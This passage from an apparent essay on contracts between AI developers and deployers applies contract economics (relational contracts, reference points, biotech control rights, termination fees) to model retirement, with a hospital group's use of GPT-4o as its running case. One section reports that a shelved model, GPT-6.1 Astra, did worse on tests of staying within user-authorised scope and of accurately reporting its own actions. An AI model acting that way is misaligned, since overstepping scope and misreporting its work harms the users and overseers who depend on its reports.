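3. If the deployer challenges, the developer pays a large fine to a third party. It must then choose whether to supply the model at 30, halfway between the two figures.
4. If the developer supplies, it has shown that it lied, because it would lose money at 30 if its cost were really 40. The deployer receives the fine. If the developer refuses, the challenge has failed, and the deployer pays a fine of the same size to the third party.

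A developer that overstated its true cost of 20 would supply at 30, since it has already paid the fine and can at least earn 10. It knows that this would expose the lie, so it reports a cost of 20 at the start and nobody pays a fine. The procedure lets the parties rely on a fact that they can observe but a court cannot verify.

The weak point is the third party that receives the deployer's fine when a challenge fails, because both sides would rather share the money. A lying developer could then refuse to supply so that an honest challenge fails, and collect part of the fine. Maskin and Tirole propose replacing the fine with a gamble in which the deployer either pays or receives a huge sum. The developer gains nothing from the gamble on average, but a risk-averse deployer will do a lot to avoid it. A hospital group is probably risk-averse, but its board would be unlikely to sign such a clause.

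Hart and Moore answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which such procedures don't help. This result holds if both sides are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate. Hart has since said that he is not comfortable with these assumptions. He now gives more weight to the observation that nobody seems to use the procedures, and concludes that real people are not as rational as the theory requires. Frydlinger and Hart also note in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (2024) that the procedures are not used in practice.

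Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier procedure of this type and found that a substantial number of people did not tell the truth even when both sides knew the value of the good. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines led people to retaliate against partners who had used the arbitration clause legitimately. But when they redesigned the procedure to allow for this, truth-telling became common, which suggests that better-designed procedures might work.

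Maskin and Tirole used their procedure to show that being unable to describe a future change is not enough to explain a gap in a contract. They did not claim that anyone should use the procedure as it stands. Maskin accepts that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their future gains and losses. This seems a serious difficulty with AI models, whose abilities have changed so much within a single contract term. He also leaves the cost of writing terms out of his argument.

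The objection still helps a deployer tell which terms need a description of the future and which don't. Maskin remarks that ordinary options often work on a similar logic. The hospital group could ask for the right to keep its version of GPT-4o for six months after any retirement date, at a price fixed at signing, without knowing anything about the model's successor.

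## When will a party keep a promise that no court would enforce?

Without an option to keep its old model, the hospital group has to rely on informal assurances, such as an account manager's remark that GPT-4o will remain available for its summaries until the spring. Such a remark would be hard to enforce in court, so its worth depends on what the developer would lose by going back on it.

### Doing business without the contract

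Companies have long relied on promises that no court would enforce. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Most larger firms planned important deals in detail, but people seldom looked at the contract once a deal was under way. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. Seven interviewees worked for firms that used contracts to supply whatever quantity a customer needed. These contracts were probably unenforceable in Wisconsin, but none of the seven thought that mattered.

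Firms mostly behaved well anyway, because sellers wanted repeat orders and buyers swapped stories about bad suppliers at trade meetings. A salesman might have dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years. Macaulay warned that his sample might be considerably biased, because 17 of the 43 companies made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products.

Macaulay's explanation of why manufacturers needed so little law fits AI services badly. Buyers could test most products against a specification, which left little room for disagreement about quality, but doctors can disagree in good faith about whether an AI-written summary is good. Staff on the two sides often knew each other, whereas a deployer that orders through a web page may never speak to anyone at the developer. Personal ties also stopped helping once a relationship was over, and a car dealer who had lost the franchise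 had no future orders to protect. Macaulay thought the most common business contract case in the appeal courts was probably a dealer suing a manufacturer for wrongly ending its franchise.

The term "relational contracting" for such arrangements comes from Ian Macneil, an American law professor. He set out the idea in a long article in 1974 and then in a book, *The New Social Contract*, as Kay recounts in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*. Macneil placed contracts on a line from one-off exchanges to long and complex relationships, and he thought that norms such as reciprocity and solidarity matter more towards the relationship end. A single request to a model, paid for by the token, is about as one-off as an exchange can be. The hospitals' months of testing and rewriting belong near the other end, though perhaps only the hospitals see the deal that way.

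Economists use the term "relational contract" more narrowly than Macneil does. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, leave out his norms and consider only the value of future dealings. Promises that rest on this value can cover facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify, such as a decline in the quality of the summaries. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, thinks that almost all contracts combine such promises with terms that a court can enforce.

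### What a broken promise costs

Suppose the developer has promised the hospitals another year of GPT-4o after the retirement date. Keeping the promise costs it c, mostly the money it could have made by using the same computers for something else. In every later year, the developer makes b more profit from the hospitals if they still trust it than if they don't. The value today of a dollar that the developer expects in a year's time is δ, which is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the hospitals may leave for reasons unrelated to the promise. A developer that values next year's dollar at 95 cents and sees an 84 per cent chance that the hospitals will still be customers has a δ of about 0.8.

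If the developer keeps its word, it pays c now and receives b in each later year. Those later gains are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1−δ). If it breaks its word, it saves c and loses all of them. So it keeps the promise when

c ≤ δb/(1−δ)

Baker and colleagues write the same multiplier as 1/r, where r is the interest rate for one period.

Suppose b = 5 and c = 12, in thousands of dollars. At δ = 0.8 the future is worth 20, which is more than c, so the developer keeps the old model running. At δ = 0.6 the future is worth 7.5, and the developer switches the model off. The developer keeps its promise when δ is above about 0.71. If it expects most of its customers to move to a rival within a year or two, its δ could easily be lower than that, even if its account manager made the promise sincerely.

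If computing power becomes scarce and c rises to 25, the developer breaks the promise even at δ = 0.8. Scarcity probably lowers b as well, because other customers are queuing for the same computers and the hospitals are easier to replace. The promise is therefore weakest when the hospitals most need it. The companies Macaulay studied had seen something similar after the Second World War, when sellers rationed goods and buyers needed a reserve of goodwill to get any.

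The hospitals could try to buy more reliability. With c at 25 and δ at 0.8, the developer needs a b of 6.25, so it would be just enough to pay it an extra 1.25 a year for as long as it keeps its promise. But the hospitals would then have a promise to keep too, and they might stop paying once they no longer need the old model. In Baker and colleagues' model, a regular fee can shift gains from one side to the other, so the promises hold only if the total gain from continuing covers both sides' temptations to break them. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, likewise found that the need for self-enforcement limits how much pay the parties can promise each other.

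Baker and colleagues assume that after a breach the injured side never trusts the other again, and the two deal on the best terms available without trust. If those terms are good enough, a relational contract may be impossible, because breaking it costs too little. Locking in the deployer has the same effect. Suppose the hospitals can't easily switch and keep buying after a breach, so the developer loses only 2 a year instead of 5. At δ = 0.8 that loss is worth 8, less than the 12 it costs to keep the promise. Easier switching therefore makes informal promises more credible and also encourages the deployer to invest.

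The hospitals don't know any of these numbers or how much their account matters to the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a party that promises payments and alone knows how good its alternatives are. If that party also has the bargaining power, it wants its alternatives to look worse than they are, so that the other side works hard for a payment that never comes. A developer that tells a customer how much it values the partnership may be exaggerating for the same reason, so the customer should give more weight to what the developer has already spent on the account.

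### One developer, thousands of customers

A developer on standard terms makes the same promises to all its customers, so if it breaks one in public, it can also lose the trust of customers the breach did not affect. At δ = 0.6, the developer abandoned the hospitals because their future business was worth only 7.5. If ten other customers hear about the breach and each takes away business worth 1 a year, the developer stands to lose 15 a year instead of 5. That future business is worth 22.5, which is enough for the developer to keep its promise.

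A developer is more likely to keep a promise for the sake of its reputation if anyone can check whether it did. Any customer can check a notice period by counting the days between the announcement and the shutdown. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is also fairly cheap to honour. Its unbroken record is consistent with a concern for reputation but doesn't show that this was the reason. OpenAI cut the notice for GPT-4o to half its stated minimum, even though customers could see that it had. Customers can only punish a developer if they have somewhere better to go, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all retire models.

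A deployer may not notice version drift, so a developer has less reason to keep an informal promise to avoid it. Suppose a developer has made such a promise, and the hospitals have an even chance of catching a breach. At δ = 0.8 and b = 5, the expected loss from a breach falls from 20 to 10, and the developer breaks a promise that costs 12 to keep. A deployer that tests its model regularly makes the developer's promises more believable, at least if the developer knows about the tests.

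A single small deployer has little leverage over the developer. Its b may be a few hundred dollars a year, while an old model needs some minimum number of servers however few people use it. The developer will keep the model running for such a customer only if larger customers want it too. Macaulay observed a similar effect of size among General Motors' suppliers, who mostly dealt as General Motors wanted. General Motors was the buyer, whereas in AI the larger party is usually the seller.

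### When people feel cheated

People who think they have been cheated get angry, in addition to weighing profit and loss. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) builds a theory on this anger. It separates performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot. For example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether the cake was good.

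In Hart and Moore's theory, people are happy to honour the spirit of a deal as long as they get what they feel entitled to. If they get less, they shade, which means doing only what the contract strictly demands. A caterer might skimp on ingredients or refuse to discuss last-minute worries. Buyers can shade too, by paying late, quibbling over details or giving a bad reference, and a deployer could stop reporting the faults it finds. The contract is the reference point for what each side feels entitled to, and nobody expects more than the best outcome it allows.

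When a contract allows several outcomes, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best. Say an item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and they have not agreed on a price. The buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to 100. Suppose each side responds to a grievance by shading, or performing less well, and that each dollar of grievance costs the other side 20 cents. At a price of 50, each feels 50 short and costs the other 10, for a total loss of 20. At 70, the buyer's grievance costs the seller 14 and the seller's costs the buyer 6, so the total is still 20. A side payment doesn't reduce the loss, because it lowers one side's grievance and raises the other's by the same amount. Hart and Moore's remedy is to fix the price at the start, while several sellers are still competing, which leaves no range of prices to disagree over.

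A fixed price can also block a deal that both sides want. One of Hart and Moore's examples, moved to an old model, has three possible futures, here equally likely:

| Future | Value of an extension to the deployer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Low value, low cost | 9 | 0 |
| High value, high cost | 20 | 10 |
| High value, low cost | 20 | 0 |

If the contract sets the price at 9, the developer refuses the extension in the high-cost future. If it sets the price at 10, the deployer refuses in the low-value future. A range from 9 to 10 allows an extension in every future, but in the last one the deployer pays 9 while the developer thinks it should have been paid 10 and shades a little. With the same 20 cents of shading per dollar, the average gain is about 9.7 at a price of 9, 10 at a price of 10, and 12.9 with the range. If one of the first two futures were very unlikely, a single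 price would do better.

Hart and Moore admitted that their assumptions about behaviour were strong and that no existing experiment precisely supported them. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) then ran an experiment, reported in *Contracts as Reference Points*. Each session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, and a buyer could offer a contract with either a fixed price or a price range. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction. Chance then set the seller's cost, which was low 80 per cent of the time and otherwise too high for a fixed-price deal to go ahead. Sellers could also deliver low quality, which cost them 5 more and reduced the item's value to the buyer from 140 to 100. A purely selfish seller would never do that, so a selfish buyer should always choose the range.

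Sellers shaded considerably under the flexible contracts and hardly at all under the fixed ones, even though buyers paid more under the flexible contracts. Fixed prices were more profitable for buyers, despite the lost deals. When the experimenters removed the competition at the start, sellers shaded significantly under fixed prices too. People seem to accept harsh terms more readily when a market has set them.

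Several developers probably competed for the hospital group in June 2025, so it may regard the original terms as the going rate. By the time it migrates to gpt-6-luna, it is dealing with one company, which sets the new model's terms without competition. If Hart and Moore's theory is right, the group will resent those terms more than it would have resented the same terms at signing. OpenAI probably would not feel the effect, since one customer's late payment hardly matters to it. Hart and Moore expect similar results when one side cannot retaliate and has to live with the grievance.

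### Writing the norms into the contract

Frydlinger and Hart propose a way to contain the same kind of anger. They argue that most people already accept some norms of fair dealing, and that the parties can strengthen these by writing them into an enforceable contract as guiding principles. The two that matter most in their theory are loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity, which means sharing resources and risks in proportion. The others are honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. The parties still include the usual clauses on price and liability, but draft them to fit the principles.

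In their model, the contract works well in normal times. Then an event it does not cover leaves the two sides worse off, and one side can make a concession worth at least as much to the other as it costs. Suppose the developer has to clear GPT-4o off its servers early, and keeping it for six more months would cost the developer 10 and be worth 20 to the hospitals. Frydlinger and Hart doubt that the hospitals would agree to pay something between 10 and 20, as calm and selfish parties would, because people dislike paying for what they believe they are already owed. So the developer concedes nothing, and the parties forgo a gain of 10. The hospitals feel 20 short and shade by 4, again at 20 cents per dollar, which brings the total loss to 14.

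With guiding principles, each side gives some weight to the other's gain when it works out what would be reasonable. If that weight is one third and x is the share of the six months that the developer grants, the developer maximises ⅔√(10(1−x)) + ⅓√(20x) by choosing x = ⅓, or two months. The hospitals give their own gain the larger weight, so they maximise ⅔√(20x) + ⅓√(10(1−x)), which gives x = 8/9, a little over five months.

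The developer decides, so the hospitals get two months. The parties now forgo a gain of about 6.7, and the disappointed hospitals' shading adds 2.2, so the loss is 8.9 instead of 14. If each side gave the other's interests equal weight, both would choose four months, the shading would stop, and the loss would fall to 3.3. Allowing the parties to bargain over the extension would recover the forgone gain but would not stop the shading.

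Frydlinger and Hart assume in their model that written principles raise the weight, and their whole result depends on this. They support the assumption with experiments on talking and promising. They cite David Sally's 1995 review of more than a hundred studies, in which communication raised cooperation by 40 per cent. A later review found that meeting face to face had a stronger effect than writing. But they also cite an experiment in which competition led buyers to use communication to influence sellers instead of reaching an understanding with them.

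Agreeing on principles takes many meetings. In an earlier version of the paper, Frydlinger and Hart concluded that the effort is worthwhile only if events the contract does not cover are fairly likely, and that principles work best alongside ordinary terms. AI agreements easily meet the first condition, since the model will usually change before the contract ends.

### The hospital doctors and other cases

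Frydlinger and Hart's main case is a dispute between the Vancouver Island Health Authority in Canada and South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors who look after hospital patients. Their 2008 contract allowed the doctors' paid hours to change with patient numbers but didn't say clearly when. As fewer family doctors treated their own patients in hospital, the group's workload grew, and the authority turned down repeated requests for more hours. Some doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended some doctors' right to practise in its hospitals.

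In 2016, after more than two years of failed negotiations, the hospitals and the doctors began working on a contract with guiding principles, and they signed it in July 2018. They now discuss the principles before every meeting. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospitals sent home patients who were less ill, and the patient count fell by 60 per cent. The contract did not mention pandemics, but the doctors rearranged their schedules to reduce their own paid hours, and nobody lost a job.

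The evidence for the improvement is what the participants told Frydlinger and Hart. Jean Maskey, one of the doctors, said the principles were "at the root of why our relationship is no longer contentious". The paper gives no before-and-after figures for costs, staff turnover or patients' health.

Two of the other cases involve ISS, a company that manages office buildings, and its Dutch contracts with the consulting firms Accenture and PwC. Accenture had paid ISS according to performance scores. ISS thought Accenture marked it down for merely meeting the contract, so it performed well in the periods when Accenture was scoring. Both companies say this stopped after they adopted the principles in 2017.

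PwC cut back its meetings at very short notice, and ISS lost a profitable line of work. PwC eventually paid ISS's share of the cost of some extra staff but did not make up the lost profit. Frydlinger and Hart found no sign that ISS retaliated. After the two companies adopted the principles, a security subcontractor's wage bill rose by more than the 2 per cent its own contract allowed, and PwC agreed to cover the difference. An interviewee thought PwC would not have done so under the old contract.

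The only case with financial results involves Telia, a Swedish telecommunications company, and its building manager Veolia. They reported savings above budget, better quality and higher margins for Veolia. But Telia had also gone from 20 suppliers to one, which could account for some of these gains.

Frydlinger and Hart warn against strong conclusions from so few cases, and they can't separate the effect of the principles from that of the meetings and new pricing that came with them. The cases are also all successes, so companies that tried the method and gave up would not be among them. The doctors and the health authority adopted the principles when relations were about as bad as they could get, so some recovery was likely anyway. Frydlinger, a lawyer, helped develop the method and advises companies on it. He did not work on any of these deals, but colleagues of his worked on the one between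 Telia and Veolia.

The cases might also fit the simpler theory that each side behaves well to protect future business. Frydlinger and Hart object that this theory cannot easily explain why the doctors and the authority cooperated after 2016 but not before, when they had just as much future business to protect. One possible answer is that the long discussions made clear for the first time what each side was promising, and Frydlinger and Hart accept that clarity may be part of what the process achieves.

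### Would a court enforce a principle?

A duty of loyalty is vague, and Frydlinger and Hart concede that suing over it may be hard. They still think it is worth writing down, because few companies want to risk an expensive case and because new managers might ignore their predecessors' unwritten understanding. A court might still enforce the duty, since most legal systems have some doctrine of good faith, and courts in Canada and Britain have recently used the notion of a relational contract to interpret that doctrine. But good faith has no agreed meaning, so neither side can be sure how a judge would interpret the clause. An opportunist can also exploit the vagueness by threatening a lawsuit to extract a concession.

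Courts offer less help when the parties have only promised to work something out later. Hart and Moore note that the law usually presumes either side may walk away from an agreement to agree if the talks fail. Even if the hospital group persuaded a judge that OpenAI had been disloyal, the cap on damages in the standard terms would probably limit what it could recover.

The bigger obstacle for most deployers is getting such a contract. A developer cannot hold weeks of workshops with thousands of customers, though it might with a large integrator or a government. It could publish its own principles for everyone, as some large buyers do for their suppliers, but Frydlinger and Hart expect more from principles that both sides have discussed and agreed on. Even with agreed principles, the developer would still decide about GPT-4o. In the example, it granted two months when the hospitals thought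 they deserved five, and they had no right to the other three.

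## Who should hold the right to change or end the arrangement?

Before it signed in 2025, the hospital group could have asked for a right to those extra months or for some control over when its model changes. Drug companies and small biotechnology firms have bargained over such rights since at least 1978, and economists have read several hundred of their contracts.

In a typical biotechnology alliance, a small firm does most of the research on a new drug, and a large pharmaceutical company pays for it and later handles most of the marketing and sales. When they sign, neither knows what the drug will be or whether there will be one. Of every 10,000 compounds screened, about five reach clinical testing and one wins approval, according to industry figures cited in Häussler's *Can't Buy Me Rights!* (2006), and the process takes 10 to 15 years. Much of the bargaining is therefore about who will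 make later decisions. A deployer that signs a two-year contract for a model likely to be replaced within a year has the same problem on a shorter timescale.

### Contribution, bargaining power and cash

Much of this research tests a theory that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1994. In their model, a research firm works for a customer that funds it, under a contract that can specify the funding but not the research effort. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, control should go to the side with more influence over whether the project succeeds. Häussler explains that who actually gets control also depends on each side's bargaining power and cash.

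Suppose the research firm owns the results. Its staff work hard, the project is worth $100 million on average, and the two sides split that equally. If the funder owns the results instead, the researchers expect nothing beyond their budget and put in less effort. The project is then worth $70 million, all of which goes to the funder. The project is worth $30 million more when the research firm owns the results, but a funder that can dictate terms keeps ownership because it gets $70 million that way and only $50 million otherwise. The research firm would gain $50 million from ownership, so it would be willing to pay the funder $20 million or $25 million for it. But a firm that needs someone else to fund its research rarely has that much money.

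Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) tested Aghion and Tirole's theory in a laboratory with 576 participants. As the theory predicted, ownership affected how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. But communication reduced the problem of customers being reluctant to give up ownership to a partner without cash.

### Who got control in practice

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, counted how many of 25 control rights went to the funder in each of 200 drug development alliances. The rights included manufacturing the drug, marketing it and shelving the project. Research firms with more money kept more of the rights, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that research firms should keep more rights in early projects, when their effort should matter most and is hardest to specify in a contract, but funders got more rights in early projects than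 in later ones. This may be partly because firms with immature technology also tend to be short of money.

Lerner and Merges also studied three companies closely in their *Supplemental Materials for "The Control of Technology Alliances"* (1998). One was ALZA, a Californian drug-delivery company. When it negotiated with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, a super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects, and the power to block other alliances. Despite these rights, ALZA's researchers still decided what they did each day, going around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignoring them, and the two companies agreed to separate in November 1981.

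ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a large partner would drag out talks until ImmuLogic ran short of cash. So it sold shares to the public in May 1991 and signed an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that December, keeping an equal role in planning American marketing. A deployer would likewise do well to bargain before it depends on one developer.

In 1992, Repligen and the drug company Eli Lilly divided control by subject. Repligen would control development of its lead product, a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, and Lilly would control marketing, where it had far more experience. Repligen also kept manufacturing, unless it ran into severe trouble with regulators. In return, it accepted a lower royalty than the parties had first planned, but it could sell the drug to Lilly for more than it expected to spend making it. The project reached its first human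 trials in thirteen months. Lilly extended it in June 1995, then cancelled it three months later, citing a change in its own priorities.

A shortage of money seems to make alliances less successful as well as more one-sided. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, studied 200 agreements from 1980 to 1995. Those signed when biotechnology firms could raise little money on the stock market more often gave the larger company most of the control, and were significantly less successful. They were less likely to lead to an approved drug, according to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*. Some of the failures may have occurred because weak firms with weak projects are more likely to seek a partner in a bad year. But the partners were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market recovered, which suggests that the small firms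 had accepted terms they disliked because they had no alternative.

Bargaining power doesn't fully determine who holds these rights, though. Häussler surveyed German biotechnology firms on 30 alliances with pharmaceutical companies. The biotechnology firms generally held fewer rights than their partners, but the pharmaceutical companies gave up critical rights when the outcome depended on the smaller firm's effort. The survey covered few alliances and only one side of each, so it can't show how common this is. Several managers she interviewed said that large companies had learned to offer fairer deals after too many hard bargains went wrong.

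### A right to leave that costs something

Drug companies that fund research worry that researchers will spend the money on other projects. The worry is reasonable, because the typical research firm in Lerner and Malmendier's (2008) *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* had signed four other agreements in the previous three years. If the parties can name a promising compound when they sign, they can list the experiments in the contract. If they can't, a court would struggle to tell diverted effort from honest exploration. A court can easily tell whether the funder has ended the alliance, however, so Lerner and Malmendier attach the consequences to termination.

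In their contract, the funder may end the alliance at any time. If the funder continues, it gets the rights to the planned drug, and the researchers keep the rights to any side discoveries. If it ends the alliance, it gets both sets of rights, which gives the researchers a reason to concentrate on the drug. But the funder might also end the alliance when the researchers have done nothing wrong.

Suppose the drug is worth $100 million if the researchers concentrate on it and $60 million if they don't. Side discoveries are worth 40 to the researchers in the first case and 70 in the second, but only half as much to the funder. A funder that leaves can still get nine-tenths of the drug's value on its own. With no right to terminate, the researchers chase side discoveries, because 70 is more than 40. With a free right to terminate, the funder abandons even honest researchers, because leaving brings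 it 90 from the drug and 20 from the side discoveries, or 110 in all, against 100 for staying. A termination fee of 20 solves both problems:

| What the researchers did | Funder's gain if it stays | Funder's gain if it leaves and pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the drug | 100 | 90 |
| Chased side discoveries | 60 | 69 |

The funder now leaves only if the researchers have diverted their effort. The researchers expect this, so they concentrate on the drug, because they would get 40 by doing so and only the fee of 20 by diverting their effort.

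Any fee for leaving above 10 and up to 29 would work here. With a smaller fee, the funder would drop honest partners, and with a larger one it would stay with dishonest ones. If the funder needed the researchers more, it might have to pay for staying instead. Suppose the funder could get only a fifth of the drug's value alone. Leaving partners who had diverted their effort would bring it 47 and staying would bring it 60, so its threat to leave would not be credible unless the contract charged it at least 13 to continue.

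Lerner and Malmendier then looked for this design in 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. Some right to terminate appeared in 97 per cent of them. In 39 per cent the funder could leave without citing a specific event such as a bankruptcy, and in 11 per cent it also took broad rights when it left. This combination appeared in 15 per cent of the agreements with no specific lead product and in 9 per cent of the others. The gap remained after controlling for the year, the type of product and the research firm's finances. It seemed to come from the combination, since termination rights alone were no more common when the research was hard to specify.

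The evidence has limits. Lerner and Malmendier counted the right to terminate for breach as an unconditional termination right because it works much like one in practice. Their regressions cover termination and property rights but not the payments, so their account of the fee rests on theory. They also concede that they can't observe bargaining power directly, and research firms without a well-defined product may simply have had to accept harsher terms.

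### Dividing the rights over a model

An Anthropic customer with no spending commitment already has half of the funder's option, since it can leave at any time. But it would take only its own data and test results, so its threat to leave is weak. Anthropic and the other developers can retire a model without paying anyone. Applying the biotechnology contracts to AI would mean dividing several rights that standard terms leave almost entirely with the developer.

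In *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances*, Haeussler and Higgins (2012) argue from a survey of biotechnology firms that control should go to the partner best able to use it, and that a firm can do better by trading away a right its partner is better placed to use. On this view, a hospital group shouldn't want to decide how a developer updates a model. It can't tell which changes are sound, and the developer has to repair security flaws without consulting its customers first. The hospitals do know when their doctors have time to retest, so they could hold the right to choose the date of the switch within an agreed window. Repligen and Lilly divided their work in a similar way.

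A right to roll back to the previous version after a change also suits the deployer, because it is the first to see that allergies have slipped to the last line. This right probably costs the developer little for a few weeks after an update, while the old version is still on its servers, but more with each month after that. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for a short rollback period but not an indefinite one.

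The right to leave is worth more to the deployer if it doesn't have to pay for months it won't use. The hospitals would owe the rest of their minimum spend unless they could show cause for leaving. A clause that cancels the balance whenever the developer retires the model named in the order form would avoid a dispute over whether the retirement counts as cause.

The closest equivalent to the funder's broad rights would be a copy of the model. If a developer retired GPT-4o, the hospitals would receive its weights and run them, either themselves or through a hosting company. Developers have strong reasons to refuse, because the weights could leak, a rival could study them, and the developer could no longer add a filter or withdraw the model if someone found a dangerous flaw. A developer might agree more readily to keep a sealed copy on its own servers for a fixed period and run it for the deployer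 at a set price. The developer could still break this promise, but the breach would be easy to prove.

### Paying to retire a model

A paid termination right for model retirement could have terms like these:

1. The developer may retire the version at any time. If it gives six months' notice, it owes nothing.
2. For each month of notice that is missing, it pays the deployer a sum fixed at signing, say $10,000.
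3. The deployer may cancel the rest of its minimum spend from the day of the announcement.
4. The developer owes no fee if it withdraws the model from every customer, and stops using it itself, because of a legal order or a danger that it describes in writing.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, so under these terms it would owe the hospitals $30,000, which might cover the doctors' extra hours. The hospitals would not have to prove what the rush cost them, because the payment depends on the length of notice, which is easy to check. A fixed sum also gives them no reason to inflate their costs.

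A fee owed to one customer for retiring a model early would hardly change the developer's decision, because the same servers run the model for everyone. Suppose keeping the old model for three more months costs the developer $5 million. If a hundred customers have a clause requiring the fee, retiring the model early costs $3 million in fees, and the developer goes ahead. If two hundred have it, the fees come to $6 million, and the developer waits. When enough customers have the clause and the fees roughly match the disruption, the developer retires the model early only if the computers are worth more to it than the disruption costs its customers.

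As in the drug example, the fee can be too high as well as too low. A developer facing a ruinous fee would keep running an obsolete model that few people need, and deployers would have less reason to prepare for the next one. The developer would presumably also raise prices to cover the clause. The clause would suit a hospital more than a company that uses the model to draft marketing emails.

The fourth term is the hardest to write. OpenAI's policy already lets it shorten notice for safety reasons. If citing safety also cancelled the fee, developers would have a reason to cite it often. Requiring the developer to give up the model itself discourages false safety claims, though a developer would lose little by giving up an old model it no longer needs.

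### The safety case for acting alone

Developers can argue that they should not have to ask permission or pay before withholding a model they consider dangerous. They run tests that no customer could run, and they see misuse across all their customers, while each deployer sees only its own traffic.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately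 reported what it had done, Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Both would matter a great deal to a hospital, which could not easily have found either problem by comparing a few hundred summaries with charts.

More releases may slip for similar reasons. Earlier in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

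If OpenAI had signed contracts promising its large customers a more capable model by October, it would have had to choose between breaking them and releasing Astra. Deployers therefore have good reason not to seek a binding date for a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers have good reason not to give one.

Shelving Astra delayed a model that customers did not yet have, so it disrupted nothing deployers were already running. Withdrawing a model in use is harder on deployers, but the case for letting the developer act alone may be stronger there, because the danger has already reached the public. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns which allocation of rights creates the most value for the two parties. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims are not parties to the contract. A developer and a deployer could agree on terms that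 suit them both but leave a dangerous model running for six months.

The developer should probably keep the right to suspend a model for safety and owe customers only a refund for what they can't use. Any further fee could make the developer hesitate to suspend the model.

### The deployer's case

Deployers can answer that a sudden withdrawal is sometimes dangerous in itself. If a hospital's summaries stop overnight, doctors who rely on them have to go back to reading whole charts mid-shift. Anthropic's terms leave such losses with the customer, so the developer has little financial reason to consider them. The replacement also brings risks that nobody has tested for in that use. To the hospitals, switching in a hurry from GPT-4o to a model that puts allergies last looks less safe than keeping GPT-4o.

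The deployer often knows better than the developer whether a particular danger matters in its own product. The dispute over Fable 5 was about finding and exploiting software flaws, but a hospital using the model only to summarise patient notes would have lost it too. A developer with more choice than Anthropic had under the government's order could block the risky requests and leave the rest of the service running. The parties could agree in the contract that the developer should prefer a narrower measure like this when one would work.

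Developers also act from a mix of safety and business motives, and customers can't always tell from a short notice which came first. Some customers see the developer's control itself as a danger, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

These arguments mostly concern how a developer uses its power and who bears the cost. They support requiring written reasons, the narrowest measure that works, release from the minimum spend, and a fee when the reason is commercial. They give little support to a deployer's veto over safety decisions.

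### One project and one shared product

The clearest problem with the comparison to biotechnology is the number of customers. A drug company pays for one project, and if it ends the alliance, two firms bear the main losses. Thousands of deployers share one AI model. If each of them could veto its retirement, a single holdout could force the developer to keep running it for a handful of users. If each could demand its own rollback, the developer would have to maintain many versions at once and fix security flaws in all of them.

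Because customers share the model, they also can't use the threat that makes the biotechnology contract work. The funder in that contract can take the patents because the research firm was working on that project for that funder. A developer can't transfer GPT-4o to a hospital group when it has sold other customers access to the same model. The developer also isn't diverting customers' money when it spends its revenue on a successor, because they pay to use the model, not to fund a research programme.

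In AI, the large company also usually does the work, whereas in most of the biotechnology alliances it paid a small company to do it. Control went to the financially stronger side in both, and this is the biotechnology finding that applies best to AI. It also means that the deployers who most need protection from sudden changes are the least likely to get it by bargaining.

The comparison fits better when a deployer commissions its own model. If a government or a large integrator pays a developer to train a specialised model, there is one project and one funder, and the parties can agree in advance who gets the weights if the developer drops it. A hospital group that tunes a standard model falls in between. It could own its training examples and test results outright, but the tuned model would be useless without the developer's base model.

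## What happens when the two sides dispute permitted uses after signing?

Most deployers accept the developer's usage policy, which limits what they can use the model for. A hospital group that only summarises patient notes has little reason to object. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected strongly. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic has gone before two courts, so an unusual amount of the negotiation is on the public record.

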